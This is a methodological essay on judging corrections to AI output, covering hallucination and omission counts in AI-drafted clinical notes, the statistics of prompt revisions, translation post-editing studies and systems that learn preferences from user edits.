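Each experiment covered one note from each of 25 consultations, nearly always mock ones in primary care. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript. They labelled a note sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. When the two doctors disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

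Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 contained hallucinations (1.47%), and the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Hallucinations were rarer but more often dangerous, since 44% were major, compared with 17% of omissions. Most hallucinations were fabrications (82) or negations (56), in which the note denied something relevant. In one negation, a patient reported feeling tired and hot, but the note recorded that there were no other significant symptoms.

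The plan section had the most major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues give 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These figures correspond to whole numbers of errors only if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations, which would put about 40 of the 84 major ones in the plan. The patient's current problem accounted for 55% of the major omissions.

The totals pool all 18 experiments, apparently including one in which clinicians wrote the notes, so they don't describe any one prompt. A single abandoned workflow produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

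A rate of 1.47% also sounds low because it is a share of sentences. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so hallucinations scattered at random would affect about 35% of notes. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, contrast the sentence rate with another study's finding that 42% of summaries contained at least one hallucination. Much of that gap could arise because one study counted sentences and the other counted whole summaries. In their own tests, Bedi and colleagues used a later model, Llama-3.3-70B, to summarise medical conversations. GPT-5 labelled 4.4% of the summary sentences as unsupported and 11.4% of the source sentences as wrongly left out. Both rates are about three times those from CREOLA, but the model, the conversations and the labelling all differed.

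### From labelled errors to new instructions

Some of the labelled errors suggested obvious instructions. One major omission was a patient's statement that they had no allergies. The prompt in experiment 3 had a heading for allergies but no rule about negative findings. The prompt in experiment 8 included instructions to record every important negative finding that the clinician had elicited, such as the absence of fever, and to include a statement about drug allergies in every note. It also required a status for each medical problem, with "unknown" as an option so that the model did not have to guess whether a problem was suspected or confirmed.

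A second series of prompts, starting with experiment 6, produced notes for the fixed fields of an electronic record. By experiment 11, Asgari and colleagues had added similar style rules, narrowed the task to the patient's key clinical problems, and allowed only four headings: Description of Problem, History, Examination and Comments.

In experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Compared with experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The researchers dropped the method without further assessing its clinical safety.

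Extra steps don't always make a note worse. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, tested a workflow that drafts a hospital discharge summary from two documents, adds information from the remaining notes one at a time, and then checks for unsupported claims. With every model they tried, the workflow included more of the facts physicians had marked as essential than a single prompt did. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 48% to 65%. One difference is that this workflow returns to the original notes at each step, while a draft written from a list of facts can't recover anything missing from the list.

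### A test for two counts

Experiments 3 and 8 used the same number of consultations, so if the two prompts were equally prone to major omissions, each omission would be as likely to occur under one as under the other. The 34 major omissions would then behave like 34 tosses of a fair coin. The exact test asks how often such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10. If *n* is the total and *b* the smaller count,

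*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *b*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the result is above 1, *p* is 1. For major hallucinations, which fell from 4 to 1, there are five tosses and 32 possible sequences. Six of these have at most one head and six have at most one tail, so *p* is 12/32, or 0.38.

The counts in the following table come from a 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues, which also gives the figures for minor hallucinations in experiments 3 and 8. The *p*-values come from applying the exact test to the published counts, not from the preprint.

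| Comparison | Type of error | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules (3 to 8) | Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| | Minor hallucinations | 5 | 7 | 0.77 |
| | Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 0.02 |
| | Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 0.004 |
| Fixed fields, first and last versions (6 to 11) | All hallucinations | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| | Major omissions | 61 | 0 | Under 0.001 |
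| | Minor omissions | 130 | 54 | Under 0.001 |
| Extracting facts first (3 to 5) | Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 | Under 0.001 |
| | Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 | Under 0.001 |
| | Major omissions | 24 | 47 | 0.009 |
| | Minor omissions | 114 | 188 | Under 0.001 |

Asgari and colleagues describe the fall from four to one as a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, but it is weak evidence of any reduction. Even if experiment 8 had produced none, *p* would have been 2/16, or 0.125, so no improvement on a starting count of four could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The total number of hallucinations fell only from nine to eight.

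The test also assumes that both prompts gave the model the same number of opportunities for error. This is reasonable for omissions, because the transcripts were the same. For hallucinations, it holds per note but perhaps not per sentence, because a model told to be concise writes fewer sentences in which it could invent something. If one prompt produced 40% of the sentences, the test should assume that each hallucination had a 40% chance of coming from that prompt.

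A more serious problem is that errors within a note may not be independent, which would make these *p*-values too small. Each transcript sentence that a note leaves out counts as one omission, so leaving out one exchange about smoking could add four to the count. If omissions always came in pairs, the fall from 24 to 10 would be a fall from 12 independent failures to 5, and *p* would rise from 0.02 to 0.14. For minor omissions, *p* would rise from 0.004 to about 0.05.

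The largest changes would probably remain significant after such a correction. If the 61 major omissions in experiment 6 came from only ten notes, and all ten improved, a test that counts notes would still give *p* = 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. The rise in major hallucinations after fact extraction would also remain significant if the hallucinations came in pairs. But by the rule of thumb for clean replays, the share of notes with a major omission in experiment 11 could be as high as 3/25, or 12%.

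A better analysis would compare the two notes for each transcript. Suppose major omissions fell for 12 transcripts, rose for 4 and stayed the same for 9. If we leave out the ties, the exact test on 12 against 4 gives *p* = 0.08. Each transcript counts once however many errors its notes contain, so this test allows for errors that cluster in the same note. It ignores the size of each change, though, so it may miss a real improvement that the totals would show.

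Asgari and colleagues also conclude that notes from their best prompts had fewer errors than notes written by people. They compare only the major errors in the model's notes with an earlier study's count of about one error and four omissions per human-written note. With minor errors included, experiment 8 still has fewer omissions, at 3.4 per note, but the margin is small and different people did the counting. Experiment 17 provides better evidence because it compares the two directly. Clinicians wrote notes from the same transcripts, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

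### Why the first count is often too high

Teams tend to revise a prompt after a bad result, and a bad result is usually partly bad luck. Because of regression to the mean, the count that follows an unusually high one tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has changed.

The 18 experiments averaged about 16 major omissions. Suppose a prompt's true average is 16 per 25 notes, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and a team rewrites the prompt only after a count of 20 or more. The counts that lead to a rewrite will average 22. The next count will average 16 even if the rewrite has no effect, so the team will typically see a fall of about 27%.

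Asgari and colleagues used a temperature of zero, but that doesn't remove this problem, because any rewording of the prompt slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. A change with no real benefit can therefore still add or remove a borderline fact in a note. The doctors also add variation, because they have to judge which missing sentences are clinically relevant.

The remedy is to rerun the old prompt alongside the new one on new inputs. The old prompt's second error count is a fair measure of its error rate because nobody chose that count for being high.

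### Choosing the best of many prompts

Trying many prompts and keeping the best one distorts the later count in a similar way. Part of the winning prompt's score is probably luck, so the score usually overstates how well the prompt will do on other inputs, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

If all 18 experiments had the same true average of 16 major omissions, chance alone would typically produce about 9 in the best and 23 in the worst. That difference is almost as large as the gap between experiments 3 and 8. The experiments clearly weren't all equal, since the reported counts run from 0 to 61, but a difference of 14 is weak evidence when someone has many results to choose from. Eighteen experiments offer 153 possible pairs, and Asgari and colleagues present experiments 3 and 8 in a table of prompt changes that reduced errors. The *p*-value of 0.02 would be valid only if they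 had chosen this comparison before seeing the counts.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement. In a simplified form, it is

(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If σ is eight percentage points and half the variance is noise, the best of four prompts will look about four points better than it is, and the best of 16 about seven.

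The formula assumes a fresh set of examples for each choice. Hu and Tang also studied what happens when a program keeps reusing the same set. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as solving arithmetic problems, keep any version that scored higher, and repeat. They then compared each final score with accuracy on 600 examples not used in the choices. The final score was too high by 13 to 20 points when the choices used 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256.

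The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace. A team that edits prompts by hand may do better than these models, but it has reason to trust its tenth revision less than its first. Stricter tests at each step did not reliably produce a better final prompt in these experiments.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why this bias arises even though nobody is training the model. The prompt itself is fitted to the examples, so the examples used to choose it cannot also give an unbiased measure of its quality.

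### The same 25 transcripts

Reusing transcripts makes the comparison between two prompts fairer because a difficult consultation counts against both. But each revision responds to errors in those particular consultations. A rule about recording allergies should help elsewhere, while a rule that fixes one unusual conversation may not improve the next patient's note and may even make it worse.

A small set of examples can also hide a difference between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Two of these prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 other examples.

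Some gains carry over to new tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program searched for a better prompt using 24 research tasks. On 500 tasks about other topics, the new prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the original 24, but with so many new tasks, chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Several changes at once

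Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one parameter at a time, but they counted the whole prompt as one parameter. Between experiments 3 and 8, they replaced the template, added the status of each problem, and wrote rules on negatives, allergies, quantities and medication lists. They also removed a warning that every decision was "life or death" and an instruction not to suggest causes the physician had not given.

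If omissions really fell, the new rule on negatives is a plausible reason, but the new template could have had the same effect by giving the model more places to record information. The removed instruction on causes might even have been useful. Removing it could have led to more invented causes while another change prevented other hallucinations, and neither effect would be visible in the totals.

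*Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, recommends correcting one deficiency per revision. A quicker method is to test two changes together in four versions of the prompt: neither change, only the rule on negatives, only the "unknown" option, and both. Comparing the two versions with the rule on negatives to the two without it estimates the rule's effect. Grouping the same notes by whether the prompt had the "unknown" option estimates that option's effect. This method also shows whether the two changes interfere with each other, although detecting that reliably takes more notes.

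If a bundle of changes works on new inputs and has no visible drawback, an organisation can adopt the whole bundle without separating the effects of each change. Separating them is worthwhile when one of the changes makes notes longer or seems to cause a new kind of error.

### A revised prompt on new intensive care cases

In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) used physicians' error labels to revise a prompt, then ran the revised prompt on new cases. The cases were simulated ward rounds, in which several staff discuss a patient. Two physicians divided the first case into separate pieces of information and labeled each as correct, omitted, partly wrong or invented in the model's note.

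Most of the errors were omissions, particularly from the plan. The second version of the prompt asked more explicitly for completeness, the third required a subsection for orders and medications, and the fourth adapted the wording to Claude models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy on the first case went from 57% to 61%, then 74%, then 69%. With another model, accuracy fell from 66% to 43% after the first revision. A prompt change that helps one model may harm another, though with only one case, these differences could easily be due to chance.

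The researchers then ran the fourth version on the first case and four new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 69% across the five, the same as its earlier result on the first case. This suggests that the final prompt's accuracy was not limited to the case used to write it. It doesn't show that the revisions helped on new cases, because the researchers did not run the original prompt on them. If the original prompt also scored 69% on the four new cases, the revisions would have improved accuracy only on the first case. Testing this would have required four more notes per model.

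Verma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became available during the study. It averaged 80% on the same five cases with the same prompt. The 11-point gain is about as large as that from all three prompt revisions on the first case, though part of it may come from length, as the newer model's notes were about twice as long. If a vendor upgrades the model in the same month that a hospital changes its prompt, a fall in the corrections recorded in the hospital's edit log could be entirely due to the upgrade.

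In one prompt change, the researchers added subsections for most organ systems so that the model would omit less, but the model sometimes filled in subsections for systems nobody had discussed. A team that counted only omissions would have missed these errors.

### A check that separates luck from improvement

A better test starts by setting aside some consultations before anyone works on the prompt. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, when they optimised prompts for detecting errors in medical notes. They used 65 consultations to develop and choose prompts, and kept another 47 for the final test. Splitting by consultation matters because two notes about the same visit share its difficulties, so if one were in each group, the final test would not be on new material.

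The team then runs the old and new prompts on the reserved consultations, several times each. Reviewers should see the notes in random order without knowing which prompt produced them, a precaution missing from the study by Verma and colleagues. The team should also decide in advance which error the new prompt is meant to reduce, but still count the others in case they rise.

The number of consultations needed depends on how common the error is. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the error rate at the 0.05 level, the old prompt has to produce about 47 independent errors. That takes about 50 consultations at experiment 3's rate of major omissions, and nearly 300 at its rate of major hallucinations. Both numbers double if the errors come in pairs. As with the shop's replays, rerunning the same consultations can't replace adding new ones.

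If the fix concerns a particular situation, the team can save effort by testing it only on consultations where that situation arises. For instance, a rule about negatives needs consultations in which patients deny relevant symptoms. The team still needs an ordinary sample to check for side effects.

Using a language model to count the errors would make a large test cheaper, but the model may miss omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight model-based checkers pairs of notes that differed by one error. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when someone had added or altered a fact, but in only 50% to 63% when someone had removed one. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each in the note worked better, but even the more sensitive of two such methods detected only 37% of the notes with omissions. Clinicians should therefore count the errors themselves when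 a new prompt is supposed to reduce omissions, or at least check enough notes to measure how many omissions the software misses.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused examples removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. A surprisingly large improvement is worth checking on another sample.

*Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* advises testing refinements on development data, never on the final evaluation set. A team can easily break this rule by accident if the new prompt does badly on the reserved consultations and they study the errors to write another version. Those consultations have then become development data, so the next version needs new ones, which a hospital can collect from the following week's visits.

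## Translators and professional writers: needed corrections and changes of taste

The doctors who labelled errors in the 18 prompt experiments had a written definition of an error, but most people who correct drafts work without one and change whatever they think should be different. A count of their changes therefore mixes needed corrections with changes of taste. Translation researchers have studied this problem longest, because translators were correcting machine drafts well before language models could write a medical note.

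Translators call it post-editing when a person corrects a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. Most of the systems in research on post-editing could only translate, and better ones have since replaced them, but the findings about the people who correct the drafts are less likely to be out of date.

### One score for two different edits

The usual measure of post-editing, which Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) used in *DivEMT*, is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. It counts the translator's changes and divides them by the length of the corrected text:

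HTER = (insertions + deletions + replacements + moves) / words in the corrected text

Suppose a German contract says that customers cannot cancel within 14 days, but the draft translation reads "Customers can cancel within 14 days." One translator changes "can" to "cannot". Another misses the error but changes "Customers" to "Clients" because she prefers the word. Each replaced one of six words, so both have an edit rate of 17%, although the second translator's version still reverses the contract's meaning.

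A single edit can also combine a needed correction with a change of taste. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, give the example of "It was a thick forest", which a system translated as "Es war ein dicker Wald". German uses "dicht" for a dense forest, so "dicker" needed changing. The participant wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", which also replaces the plain "it was" with a wordier phrase. This edit has an HTER of 71% (five changes in seven words), whereas replacing only the wrong word would have given 20%.

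### Correcting and marking

In a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, ten native German speakers, most of them students of translation or interpreting, reviewed machine translations of English TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100 without changing them, and chose between the two methods for a third 100.

The participants left 26.2% of sentences untouched when marking and 0.29%, or three sentences in about a thousand, when correcting. They also corrected more than twice as many words as they marked. The drafts for the two tasks were of similar quality by automatic measures.

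Part of the gap is due to the marking tool, which gave participants no way to show that a word was missing or misplaced. But Kreutzer and colleagues also see a general tendency to over-edit, with people changing accurate, fluent translations to suit their own preferences. An agency that switched from marking to correcting halfway through the year would see far more apparent faults, even if its translation system stayed the same.

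A drawback of marking is that people did it less consistently than correcting. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa, for the share of each sentence that participants changed or marked. Between participants, alpha was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. When the same person saw a sentence again, it was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for markings. One person's marks are therefore a poor guide to how bad a sentence is. However, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, so an organisation could have several people mark a draft in the same total working time as one correction.

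### Serious errors that survive the editing

A reviewer who changes nearly every sentence can still miss the worst errors. Kreutzer and colleagues found that mistakes in meaning often survived correction if the sentence read well and had more obvious faults elsewhere. In one talk, the system had turned the name of the software cadnano into "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after correction. They compare this to the game of telephone, in which each player passes on the previous player's mistake.

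*Smarter edits?* (Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) measured how often professionals miss such errors. The researchers planted two critical errors in each of eight machine translations from English into Dutch, choosing from wrong negations, serious mistranslations and serious omissions. Eight translators each edited two texts under each of four conditions. In ordinary post-editing, they fixed 20 of the 32 planted errors (62.5%). The Wilson interval is 45% to 77%, but the actual uncertainty is somewhat wider because each translator accounts for several errors.

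Highlighting suspect passages raised the share of planted errors that translators fixed to about 90%. This probably exaggerates the practical benefit, because the researchers added highlights by hand wherever the software had missed a planted error. One of the two programs had found only 11 of the 16. If translators fix 90% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the rest, using that program alone would raise the overall share to about 82%. The benefit would be smaller if highlights drew translators' attention away from the rest of the text.

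Five of the eight translators thought the highlights had made no difference to the errors they found. This is a reason to measure catch rates with planted errors instead of asking reviewers how well they are doing.

In the fourth condition, the program also suggested a correction for each highlighted passage. On average, translators accepted about half the suggestions, but individual rates ranged from 27% to 77%. They accepted more in biomedical texts (60%) than in news (37%), perhaps because news writing is more varied and idiomatic. Many of the suggestions were preferential edits, so a rejected suggestion was not necessarily wrong.

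### Three translators per language

Sarti and colleagues had 18 professionals translate English documents into six languages, three per language. The translators wrote some translations from scratch and produced others by correcting drafts from Google Translate or mBART-50, an open model. They did not know that there were two systems.

Translators left about a quarter of Google's sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. There were also large differences between translators. Google's Ukrainian and Vietnamese translations may well have been worse, but automatic quality scores predicted the amount of editing poorly, and Vietnamese was heavily edited despite scoring well.

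With only three translators per language, one person who rewrites everything can make a system look bad in that language. This is hard to check because, outside the warm-up exercise, each translator of a given document used a different method, so no two people corrected the same Google draft in the same language.

Reviewers' overall impressions can be misleading too. Every translator worked faster with drafts than without, but four of the 18 rated post-editing as slower. Sarti and colleagues suggest that particularly bad drafts shape opinions more than typical ones. If reviewers choose when to write an edit note, their notes may have the same bias, since an irritating draft is more likely to prompt one.

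### Whether an edit was needed

The most direct way to tell a needed correction from a preference is to show the original draft to other people. Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *skLEP*, while building a set of language tests in Slovak. They translated some English tests with DeepL and had native speakers correct the results. Three other Slovak speakers judged 60 of DeepL's original translations, half of which the correctors had edited.

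By majority vote, the judges found that only 14 of the 30 edited translations had needed a correction (Wilson interval 30% to 64%). They then compared the edited versions with the originals and found that 28 of the 30 were better. At least 14 of the edits had therefore improved a translation that the same judges considered accurate.

To find out whether the model failed, an organisation should ask whether the draft was fit to use as it stood. If it asks instead whether the edit improved the text, it will count nearly every edit as evidence against the model. A second reviewer can judge whether the draft was usable. That reviewer should see the draft and its source but not the correction, because a better version can make an acceptable draft look faulty.

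The same check shows that missed errors can outnumber the needed corrections in an edit log. Of the 30 translations that nobody had edited, the judges found one that needed a correction, for a missing capital letter. The editors had changed fewer than 5% of all items, so even a low error rate among the rest can add up. If they edited 50 items in 1,000, about 23 of those edits would be needed, while one missed error in every 30 of the 950 unedited items would come to about 32. The estimate of 32 is very uncertain, since the Wilson interval for one in 30 would allow from about six to 160.

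Whether a draft is fit to use depends on its purpose. *LangMark* (2025) contains 206,983 machine-translated segments, mostly sentences or short phrases from a software company's marketing, with corrections by specialist translators. Many of the drafts were technically correct but wrong in context. One Spanish draft translated "our people" as the nation or community, when the company presumably meant its staff. A second reviewer who saw only the sentence might call the correction a preference. Reviewers who judge whether edits were needed should therefore have the same glossary and background information as the translators who made them.

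### Putting professional work in the queue

Asking for second opinions on every edit takes a lot of work. An easier method is to add unmarked control drafts, known to be good, to the queue and measure the share that reviewers edit, called the background edit rate. The planted errors in the Dutch study instead show what reviewers miss.

Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, used professional translations as controls at a multinational insurance company. They had external translators and a machine translation system each translate German business documents, then combined the two versions, taking half of the segments from each. Ten of the company's own translators corrected the result. Fischer and Läubli told them that all of it was machine translation, and to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

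| Translation | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 20 of 150 (13.3%) | 37 of 150 (24.7%) | 11.3 points |
| German to French | 67 of 237 (28.3%) | 90 of 238 (37.8%) | 9.5 points |
| German to Italian | 65 of 244 (26.6%) | 50 of 248 (20.2%) | −6.5 points |

The translators edited more than a quarter of the human segments in French and Italian. In Italian, they edited more of the human segments than of the machine segments, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Someone reading an ordinary log of the Italian drafts would see that one machine segment in five needed changes, but couldn't tell that professional translations would have done no better.

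The translators don't seem to have noticed the controls. One complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment a person had written. Fischer and Läubli hid the mixture because translators tend to think poorly of machine translation and might have judged it more harshly. An organisation that does not want to mislead its staff can tell them that the queue contains control drafts without saying which.

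Mixing human and machine translation within a document can create faults that neither version had. The human translator and the machine had used different French terms for "Einzelfirma" (sole proprietorship), and a reviewer asked for one term throughout. The machine's term was in the company's terminology list, so the reviewer was right to flag the human's. If the list had contained neither term, the reviewer might have flagged whichever came second. Using whole documents as controls avoids this problem.

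### Subtracting the background edit rate

Suppose reviewers at a translation agency check 400 machine-translated segments and 100 control segments that one professional translated and another approved. They edit 140 of the machine-translated segments (35%) and 20 of the controls (20%). If the machine-translated segments had been as good as the controls, the reviewers would still have edited about 80 of them. The edits to the other 60, or 15% of the machine-translated segments, need another explanation.

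Simple subtraction slightly underestimates the number of faulty segments, because reviewers would have edited some of those for taste anyway. Let *m* be the edit rate for the machine's segments, *b* the background rate and *e* the share of machine segments with a fault. If reviewers edit every faulty segment and edit the others at the background rate,

*m* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*, so *e* = (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

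Here *e* is 0.15 / 0.80, or about 19%. That makes 75 faulty segments, and the other 65 edits are preferential.

The 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 6 to 24 points, and most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of controls. Adding 100 controls would narrow the interval more than adding 400 machine segments.

The calculation's first assumption is that the controls contain no errors, which is why a second professional approved them. Fischer and Läubli's controls had no such check, and reviewers flagged wrong terms in 27 of the 237 human segments in French. Subtracting that rate compares the machine with ordinary professional work, not with perfect work. The second assumption is that reviewers catch every fault, and the Dutch study shows this can be far from true.

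The third assumption, that reviewers make preferential edits to machine text as often as to human text, is the hardest to defend. If reviewers dislike a phrase the machine uses constantly, their edits to it will add to the difference even where the phrase is acceptable. A second opinion on a sample of the edits, like the Slovak check, can show how much of the difference comes from taste.

The subtraction is also worth doing separately for each kind of error. In Fischer and Läubli's French documents, reviewers flagged omissions in 12 machine segments and 14 human ones, so there is no sign that the machine left out more than people did. The omissions may still need fixing, since a missing condition in an insurance document does the same harm whoever left it out, but these counts are no reason to go back to human translation.

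Control drafts also make reviewers easier to compare. Suppose one reviewer edits 50% of machine drafts and 40% of controls, while another edits 25% and 15%. The first edits machine drafts twice as often as the second, but both reviewers' edit rates are ten percentage points higher for machine drafts than for controls.

### Eight writers and fifty labels

Taste plays a part in almost every correction to a story or essay, because there is no source to check the draft against, as there is in translation. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, studied how professional writers correct such text. They began with published paragraphs, most of them fiction from the *New Yorker* and the rest travel, food and personal writing and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction. They then divided the instructions among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and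 Llama 3.1 70B, telling the models to be original and to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

Eight writers with graduate training in creative writing each edited 25 of the resulting paragraphs. They made about 1,600 edits and labelled every problem in their own words, using 50 different labels. Two of the researchers sorted the labels independently, then settled their differences and merged the groups. They kept a category only if at least four of the writers had raised it.

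| Category | Examples of the writers' labels | Writers who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | "Hackneyed" | 8 |
| Unnecessary exposition | "Fluff", "Show don't tell" | 8 |
| Awkward wording | "Weird phrasing", "Inelegant" | 8 |
| Lack of specific detail | "Overly general" | 7 |
| Purple prose | "Overwrought", "Ornamental" | 6 |
| Poor sentence structure | "Run-on sentence" | 4 |
| Inconsistent tense | "Wrong tense" | 4 |

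Eighteen writers then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, or between seven and eight per paragraph. The writers chose "Other" only ten times, which is some evidence that the list is complete, though people given seven categories will tend to use them. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that none of the three models wrote better than the others, and conclude that the models share limitations.

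Each writer also scored every paragraph before and after editing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), which uses the LAMP data, reprints a paragraph about someone waiting in a car in the rain. The draft describes the rain as "a relentless beat that mirrored the anxiety thrumming through my veins", and the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after editing. The editors were scoring their own changes, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement. A separate comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Experts generally preferred text edited by other experts to the models' own revisions, and preferred those revisions to the unedited drafts. As with the Slovak translations, this shows that the edits improved the text, but the drafts may still have been usable.

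### When shared taste is evidence of a failure

Disliking clichés is a matter of taste, but a model's use of them can still be a stable failure. Agreement between editors makes it less likely that the edits reflect one person's taste, and recurrence across drafts and models makes it less likely that the clichés are one-off errors or a quirk of one model.

If a correction came from one person's taste, other editors would seldom make it. If each of 50 phrases annoyed a random fifth of writers, about three would annoy at least four writers in a group of eight, but the probability that any would annoy all eight is about one in 8,000. The three categories that all eight writers raised are therefore much stronger evidence that a correction was needed than the two that only four raised. The same four people raised both of those, so they may pay more attention to grammar.

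However, the eight writers' judgments were not independent. All had studied or were studying in graduate writing programmes, where "show, don't tell" is standard advice. One objected to the models' habit of writing that something "seemed to" happen, which he said many writing teachers had told him to avoid. The writers also knew that a model had written the text. Their agreement shows that the drafts fell short of a standard that literary editors share. A literary magazine can treat that shortfall as a failure, but it may not matter to a company that wants cheerful product descriptions.

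A fault that recurs across many drafts is unlikely to be due to chance. The eight writers seem to have read different paragraphs, so they found clichés in separate drafts. This also means that they agreed on kinds of fault, not on particular sentences. Two writers could both object to clichés and still disagree about whether a given phrase is one.

Checking whether a fault recurs across models helps show whether switching models would fix it. Llama, Claude and GPT-4o had similar faults, so a magazine would probably have gained little by switching between them. The prompt already told the models to avoid clichés, but they still wrote them. The instruction may have reduced the number, but Chakrabarty and colleagues had no drafts written without it for comparison.

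The edit counts in LAMP should be read more cautiously than the categories. Five of the 18 writers edited 57% of the paragraphs, so the frequency of each kind of edit largely reflects what those five noticed. The corpus also contains only paragraphs by models, so it provides no baseline for how often these writers edit human prose. They would surely have made some of the 8,035 edits to a colleague's work too.

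All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. To test whether a current model has the same faults, an editor could give it a sample of the same instructions and mix its paragraphs, unlabeled, with unpublished ones by experienced writers. If editors cut clichés from 40% of the model's paragraphs and 10% of the writers', the current model has the fault too. If the two rates are about the same, the edits reflect the editors' taste more than a fault in the model.

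## Systems that turn every correction into a preference, a rule or training data

Second opinions, control drafts and replays all take time, and the model keeps making the same mistakes while people work out what went wrong. A system could instead learn from every edit as soon as someone makes it, without anyone deciding whether the edit was a needed correction, a matter of preference or a response to chance variation in the output.

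Using every correction has clear advantages. Reviewers make the edits anyway, so the data costs nothing extra. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who edit a draft have a reason to do it well because they need the result themselves, whereas the work of paid annotators usually needs checking. An edit is also more specific than a rating because it contains the better wording. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) notes that people are unreliable at choosing between two finished translations, while someone who edits a translation sets out to make a better one. Editors usually succeed, as they did in the Slovak check.

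When an assistant serves only one person, it may not matter whether her edits correct faults or express her tastes. If she turns every summary into bullet points, the assistant should start writing them that way, even if its paragraphs were fine.

### From an edit to a stored preference

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced PRELUDE, a framework for inferring what a user wants from past edits and describing it in words. Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, changes only the prompt, not the model itself.

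1. An embedding model converts the article into a list of numbers.
2. CIPHER finds the past documents whose numbers are most similar, either one or five of them, and retrieves the preference stored with each.
3. If there are five, the language model combines their preferences into a short phrase, keeping what most of them have in common.
4. The model writes the summary, with this phrase in its prompt.
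5. The user edits the summary. The edit cost is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text.
6. If the cost is above a set tolerance, the model infers a preference that would explain the edit, and CIPHER stores it with the article. If not, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used.

Gao and colleagues tested this in runs of 200 summaries or 200 emails. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, who had a different hidden preference for each of five kinds of document and four kinds of email. For example, the user wanted encyclopedia articles summarized as brief bullet points and news articles as playful stories for young children. The user first judged whether a draft met the preference and edited it only if it did not. The researchers added this step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft.

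The table gives the total edit cost of a run, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER with five retrieved preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

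CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. Using one preference for everything made summaries worse than no learning, presumably because an instruction that suits encyclopedia articles works badly for children's stories.

For summaries, 76% of the documents CIPHER retrieved were of the right kind. For emails, about 25% were, which is what random retrieval from four kinds would give. Yet the combined preference was closest to the correct one for 47% of emails. The 25% and 47% figures are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much of the gain on emails came from matching preferences to contexts.

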